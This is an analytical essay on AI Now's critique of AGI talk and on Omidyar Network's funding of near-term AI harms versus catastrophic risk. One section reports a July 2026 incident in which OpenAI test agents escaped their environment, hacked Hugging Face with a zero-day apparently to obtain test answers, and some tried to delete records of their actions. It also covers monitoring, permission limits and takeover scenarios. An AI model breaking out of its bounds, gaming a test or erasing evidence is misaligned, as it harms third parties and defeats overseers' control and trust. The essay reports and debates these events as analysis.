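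Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. In AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the opening part of *Artificial Power*, AI Now argues that talk of AGI benefits the companies that are trying to build it. The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody agrees on what AGI is or how to recognize it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of geniuses in a data center, while OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. A company can therefore always claim that it is close.
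2. There is little evidence that current methods lead to AGI. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up those methods was unlikely or very unlikely to get there.
3. The promise of AGI brings in investment and excuses its costs. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued for building more data centers despite their emissions because AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. More data centers mean more power for the companies that own them.
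4. Warnings of extinction help the companies too, because they make flawed products look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.
5. Attention to AGI crowds out present harms, and it gives engineers authority over fields that nurses, teachers and others know better.

AI Now concludes that politicians should stop putting a vague future milestone ahead of everything else. It cites the Reagan administration's billion-dollar military AI program of the 1980s, which depended on scaling up computing power and failed by its own standards, as a precedent.

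The premises about money and influence are plausible, but a claim can benefit a company and still be true. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, which is a good reason to inspect the trial but doesn't show that the drug is useless. Warnings of catastrophe also don't always help the company that makes them, since they invite regulation. Gebru answers that the companies want regulation they can control. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman 2026), she called their proposals "a ploy for regulatory capture" and a way around liability under existing laws.

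Even if she is right about the proposals, AI Now's case depends a good deal on old evidence about what AI can do. The survey dates from early 2025 and asked about only one route to AGI, and a system can do serious damage without being AGI. AI Now also endorsed the view that large models cannot create anything and only compress or remix what people have made. That view became much harder to defend in July 2026.

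### The 2026 incidents

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Hundreds of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, they used a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. OpenAI took several days to notice. PBS reported that some of the agents tried to delete records of what they had done, and that Anthropic and Meta had had similar incidents. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the Hugging Face break-in the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner 2026).

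Khlaaf gave AI Now's interpretation in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said OpenAI built agents to attack computer systems, gave them an impossible task, put them in an insecure environment and failed to monitor them. In her view, the agents had no intentions and pursued the goal OpenAI had trained them to pursue. She argued that saying they went rogue makes the product look powerful and excuses the company, and that a company that believed its models had intentions would never have tested them so carelessly.

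Much of this is convincing, and by Khlaaf's account OpenAI admitted that it had skipped minimum precautions. But a company can both be negligent and lose control of its agents. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that developers can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because it helped with their task, not because OpenAI asked them to. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk expect trouble to begin this way. Their argument doesn't depend on the agents being conscious or malicious.

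The incident was probably not a marketing stunt, since it involved law enforcement and OpenAI's own safety policy may have required the company to halt further development. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports that Gebru called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" but also thought it underplayed how serious the matter was.

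Security specialists give AI Now better support. For *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) interviewed several who took the attacks seriously and thought that ordinary measures, such as monitoring agents and limiting their permissions, could largely control the danger. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within a year, because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would work or survive. Matt Tait, who used to work at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running elsewhere, since they need machines found almost only in data centers. Tait's objection to that scenario is strong, but it doesn't cover the July attack, in which the agents didn't need to move because they could use OpenAI's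 own computers.

Researchers' opinions may also have shifted since the survey that AI Now cited. According to the Associated Press's *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), by September 2026 researchers increasingly found it plausible that AI might break away and follow its own agenda. Omidyar Network helps fund the Associated Press's AI coverage, so it supports reporting on catastrophic risk as well as groups skeptical of that risk.

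Khlaaf accepts that AI could run out of control with catastrophic results, as the Chernobyl reactor did, and says the cause would be human negligence. She therefore disagrees less than it may seem with people who fear an AI takeover. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the attack, and Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote its report, felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Khlaaf objected that METR had too little evidence for that conclusion because it had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. She wants governments to require audits as strict as those for nuclear plants, with full access to the evidence and an auditor that the company doesn't choose.

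## Whether the money favors near-term harms over catastrophic risk

None of the nonprofits that Omidyar Network named as recipients of its $30 million in 2023 works mainly on catastrophic risk. Omidyar Network may have decided that near-term harms matter more, or it may have cared about corporate power and workers and left extinction risk to other donors.

### What Omidyar Network said it wanted

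The clearest statement of a preference comes from a December 2023 Axios story, which described the $30 million as an investment "to prioritize immediate AI risks over existential AI risks". That fall, Omidyar Network had commissioned focus groups from FGS Global, a communications consultancy, to help it choose projects. Participants wanted immediate harms, such as racial bias, deepfakes and threats to intellectual property, to take priority over existential risk.

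Omidyar Network's announcement of the same money doesn't mention the focus groups or existential risk. It presents the funding as a response to the boardroom crisis at OpenAI the month before, and as a way to stop a few dominant companies from defining the technology's future. A month earlier, Jawando had spoken of "both current and extreme harms" when Omidyar Network and nine other foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. But none of the five areas the foundations chose was about keeping control of advanced AI. One area included interpretability, which for safety researchers means working out what happens inside a model, but the projects described under it dealt with bias, transparency and monopoly.

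Axios probably described the aim correctly, since both Kubzansky and a spokesperson talked to the outlet. But the ranking is in the reporter's words, and the article doesn't quote either of them making it. Jawando's phrase is first-hand, but it didn't commit anyone to a grant.

The focus groups can't have settled the choice by themselves. The examples Axios quoted don't include jobs or corporate power, the subjects of two of the $30 million's three aims, and Axios didn't report how many people took part. Larger studies also find that the public worries more about near-term harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The study was looking for ways to mobilize the public, which is a different problem from estimating risk. People in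 a focus group may well have seen a deepfake, but they are poorly placed to judge whether developers will be able to control later models.

### The Anthropic shares

Within four months of announcing the $30 million, Omidyar Network bought shares in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded partly out of concern about safety. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Kubzansky called a contact at Anthropic and offered Omidyar Network as an investor that cared about the mission as well as the returns. He was too late for the current funding round, but FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was about to sell nearly 30 million Anthropic shares. He called about a dozen foundations, and two joined him. The Ford Foundation paid $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million.

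Together they got just under 250,000 shares, at about $30 each. Omidyar Network's part was therefore about 50,000 shares, which matches its own announcement.

Omidyar Network (2024) gave Anthropic's governance as one of its main reasons for investing in the company. A "long-term benefit trust" oversees some of Anthropic's board seats, which limits the power of investors. Omidyar Network wanted to encourage such arrangements after what it called the governance failures at OpenAI. It also liked that 1,000 Americans had contributed to the principles for Claude, Anthropic's model. Kubzansky praised the company's "commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety", and Omidyar Network hoped that investors like itself would help protect it.

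The purchase is hard to reconcile with the idea that Omidyar Network thinks safety talk is just marketing, but it is much weaker evidence about priorities. It cost a twentieth of the $30 million, and an investor hopes to get the money back. Kubzansky also told ImpactAlpha that the investors' "main ask" was for workers to have a say when companies deploy AI, which is a near-term concern, even though the company they invested in is known for its fear of catastrophe.

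The three foundations conceded that they risked "impact washing", in which their good name might make Anthropic look responsible even if it failed to live up to its values. Each said it would sell if that happened. But they had no special terms, and Kubzansky said he had "no illusions" about their influence. Their threat to sell was also weak because their $7.5 million was less than 1 percent of what FTX raised from the sale.

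Selling on principle may now also mean giving up future gains on a much larger sum. Anthropic split its shares ten for one in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney (2026). Omidyar Network's holding would have become just under 500,000 shares. Anthropic (2026) went public in November at $83 a share, and at that price the holding is worth about $41 million, roughly 28 times what it cost. The contributions Omidyar's organizations have made to AI work since 2017 also happen to total $41 million, counting only those for which they have given a figure.

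It isn't clear whether Omidyar Network still has the shares. ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs*, from mid-2026, treats the three foundations as current shareholders. Omidyar Network does not appear to have said whether it has sold any since.

If Omidyar Network kept its Anthropic shares, it gains when a company criticized by its grantees does well. That could make it gentler with Anthropic or harsher with Anthropic's rivals. For example, the Economic Security Project listed Omidyar Network among the signers of a petition asking California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets as OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Restrictions on OpenAI could help Anthropic's shareholders. However, several unions and other foundations also signed, and the demand fits what Omidyar Network has long said about corporate power.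 AI Now doesn't seem to have softened its criticism because of the shares either, since in 2025 it used predictions by Anthropic's chief executive as an example of hype. Omidyar Network could remove much of the doubt by publishing its holdings in AI companies alongside its AI grants.

Grants to groups that work on catastrophic risk would be better evidence than shares of funding. The 2017 pooled fund gave $250,000, about 1 percent of its grant money, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and only part of that was Omidyar's. Another possible recipient is Encode, a youth-led group that backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. Omidyar Network didn't name Encode in December 2023, but its list of partners was incomplete, so Encode may still have received a grant.

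### Choosing groups and changing them

A funder can influence research by selection, funding groups that already hold a view, or by steering, getting groups to change their view. Selection can change a field even if no one changes their mind. If ten groups have $1 million each and five of them work on near-term harms, a donor who gives each of those five another $500,000 raises near-term work from 50 to 60 percent of the money.

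To show that the funder selected groups for their existing focus, a researcher would compare what the grantees published before their first grant with the work of similar groups that the funder considered and passed over. This is difficult with Omidyar Network because it doesn't accept unsolicited proposals and so has no rejected ones to examine. Its staff's shortlists would be the best substitute. Evidence that the funder steered grantees toward a subject would include drafts of a proposal from before and after the staff commented, or a renewal that depended on a new topic. A change of subject after a grant would also count if similar groups without the grant did not make the same change.

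AI Now's funded work moved from bias and healthcare in 2017 to corporate power in 2023, a shift that seems more likely to reflect selection than steering by the funder. ChatGPT came out in between, and the cost of building such models gave anyone studying AI a reason to look at the companies that could afford it. Data & Society also later took up data centers and the money behind them, with no known direct grant from Omidyar Network. Nobody outside these organizations has seen the correspondence that could settle the question.

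The evidence that funders shape the form of a project is stronger. Humanity AI's open call excludes projects that are mainly research, so a think tank that wants the money has to propose something different from its usual reports. A study of how people might lose control of advanced AI would also be hard to fit into the call's three subject areas, although the rules don't exclude the topic.

Self-censorship is the hardest kind of funder influence to detect, because a group that hopes to have its grant renewed may drop a topic without being asked, and neither the group nor the funder would have a record of it.

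### The money on the other side

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the natural comparison because it is the best-known foundation working on catastrophic risk from AI. Omidyar's total is too uncertain to calculate an exact ratio between the two funders' spending. Coefficient Giving also funds work, such as tests of AI models, that can help with both near-term harms and catastrophic risk.

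Humanity AI gives a better idea of the scale of funding to address near-term harms. Its $500 million commitment averages $100 million a year. Some AI philanthropy belongs to neither camp. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) mentions a group of funders, including the Gates Foundation, that will spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, social workers and others who help people in precarious situations.

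All of these sums are small next to the new AI fortunes. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put the OpenAI foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

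Nobody knows how much of this money will go to work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good and has strongly influenced AI safety research. If the co-founders spent 1 percent of their pledge on catastrophic risk, that would be $1.1 billion, more than twice Humanity AI's whole commitment. But global health and animal welfare groups also hope for a share, and the pledge's value will change with Anthropic's share price. Anthropic has named the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its fund. It has already committed $200 million to that problem, far more than any single sum an Omidyar organization has announced as its own.

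Omidyar's money is therefore unlikely to determine how the world divides its spending between near-term harms and catastrophic risk. It probably matters more to groups that study corporate power and labor, a smaller field where a few foundations supply much of the funding.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

If warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, a foundation has a good reason to favor work on present harms, because doing so would restore a balance. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It also notes that such risks had been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, so the critics had some reason to think politicians were spending time on the subject.

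Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

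The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the same rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

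One result from the second study suggests the opposite, since people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested, the drop just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). It was probably due to chance, because the third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every kind of outcome instead of one chosen at random, found no such drop.

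*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines, while the critics are mostly worried about years of news coverage and what governments and donors do. A survey respondent can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

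Critics also argue that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out attention to present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) think the reverse may be true, with ChatGPT attracting investment that then made more people worry about extinction. They also doubt that hype necessarily distracts from present harms, since AI companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

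### Two groups of researchers

Researchers on the two kinds of risk seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety to include robustness and alignment as well as existential risk, and ethics to cover fairness, accountability and present harms. Only 9.5 percent of the selected papers had keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

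The separation is real but less extreme than that percentage suggests. Half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also paired safety authors with ethics authors and could link 16.9 percent of the pairs through a chain of up to five collaborations. They would expect to link 21.5 percent if they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

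Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, departments and funding streams for the divide, though they didn't measure funding. One of the twelve conferences they studied is the fairness conference, where ethics researchers meet and which the 2017 fund helped to grow. But those researchers might have kept to themselves without Omidyar's money, and most reports by AI Now and Data & Society never appear at any of the twelve conferences. Like the survey experiments, the study doesn't measure what the money changed.

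### Objections to both kinds of donor

Many critics of catastrophic-risk philanthropy say it postpones justice for people who are already poor or marginalized. They can add that some of the largest new donors got rich from the technology they warn about. Effective altruism also has opponents on the right. According to Olson, the Trump White House has attacked it sharply, and a former official mocked a 2010 blog post in which Anthropic's chief executive compared how bad it is for an adult to die and for an infant to die.

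Defenders can reply that the source of the money is a reason to check the research, and that others can check much of it by repeating the experiments. The objection about wealth also applies to Omidyar Network, though on a far smaller scale, as long as it owns Anthropic shares. The complaint about postponed justice is harder to answer because experiments can't settle who is harmed by waiting.

Omidyar's side faces a different complaint. Roytburg and Miller report that engineers often find the recommendations of AI ethics too vague to build into a model. A word like "justice" doesn't tell an engineer what to build. The criticism is fair for some of the work, but many of the funded groups are trying to change laws and contracts rather than models, and a ban on face surveillance doesn't need to be turned into code. Some of the research has also been precise enough for engineers, as Amazon's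 use of the Oxford Internet Institute's work shows.

A more serious objection from people who fear catastrophe is that irreversible harm should come first. If they are right, each dollar might do more good when spent on catastrophic risk. But that depends on what other donors fund as well as on the size of the risk. A foundation that knows about unions, competition law and civil rights may do more good in those fields than as a late and inexperienced funder of alignment research, especially if Anthropic's founders put even a small part of their $112 billion into safety. Omidyar Network could therefore consider catastrophic risk the bigger problem and still spend nearly all of its AI money on near-term harms.
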